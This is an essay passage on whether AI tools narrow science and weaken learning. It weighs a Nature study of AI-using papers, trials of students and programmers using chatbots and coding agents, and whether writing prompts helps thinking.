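Messeri and Crockett's warning about narrower science has some support from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The team used a language model to identify which papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, measured by how widely the papers' embeddings spread out.

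Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards areas that already have plenty of data. This is plausible, and a loss of 4.63% is small. But the comparison is observational, so scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, as Anthropic's trial with social scientists suggested.

The study also provides little evidence about chatbots and coding agents. It covers several decades of AI, and LLMs were widely available only in the last few years. Most of its AI papers used methods such as image classification or prediction from large datasets. A chemist who asked ChatGPT to write a plotting script but didn't mention it in the paper would count as not having used AI. The study didn't test whether LLMs narrow science by suggesting similar ideas to everyone.

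### Does delegation leave more time to think?

Many researchers would reply that they delegate chores so they can think more. Students with AI in Contractor and Reyes' experiment did something similar. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they learned more.

The reply is convincing only if the chore teaches nothing, which is often hard to know in advance. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the typical person without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user ran into one. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught the concepts on the quiz. But in a pilot study, people without AI had also lost time on ordinary Python syntax, which had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it to the main trial.

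Setting the font size on a chart is a chore like fixing the syntax errors. Matching the two tables in the workshop example involved deciding how to count jobs that were still waiting, even though it looks like the same kind of chore. A researcher who had matched the tables by hand might have noticed the two missing jobs, wondered why they had no start time, and found the long job that blocked the machine.

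The other reply is that asking an LLM for help is a way of thinking. Pixton finds that writing out a problem for an LLM often clears it up before he gets an answer. Shen and Tamkin suggest something similar happened in their trial, where some participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions, and one spent up to six minutes on a single question. They didn't test whether this helped.

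If writing prompts does help understanding, the benefit probably comes from working out what to ask, since the people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code sent between 5 and 15 messages each and still had the lowest scores. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who pasted the task description straight into the prompt understood their code less well. In the first task of that study, agent users sent about half as many prompts as chatbot users, so they had fewer chances to put the problem into their own words.
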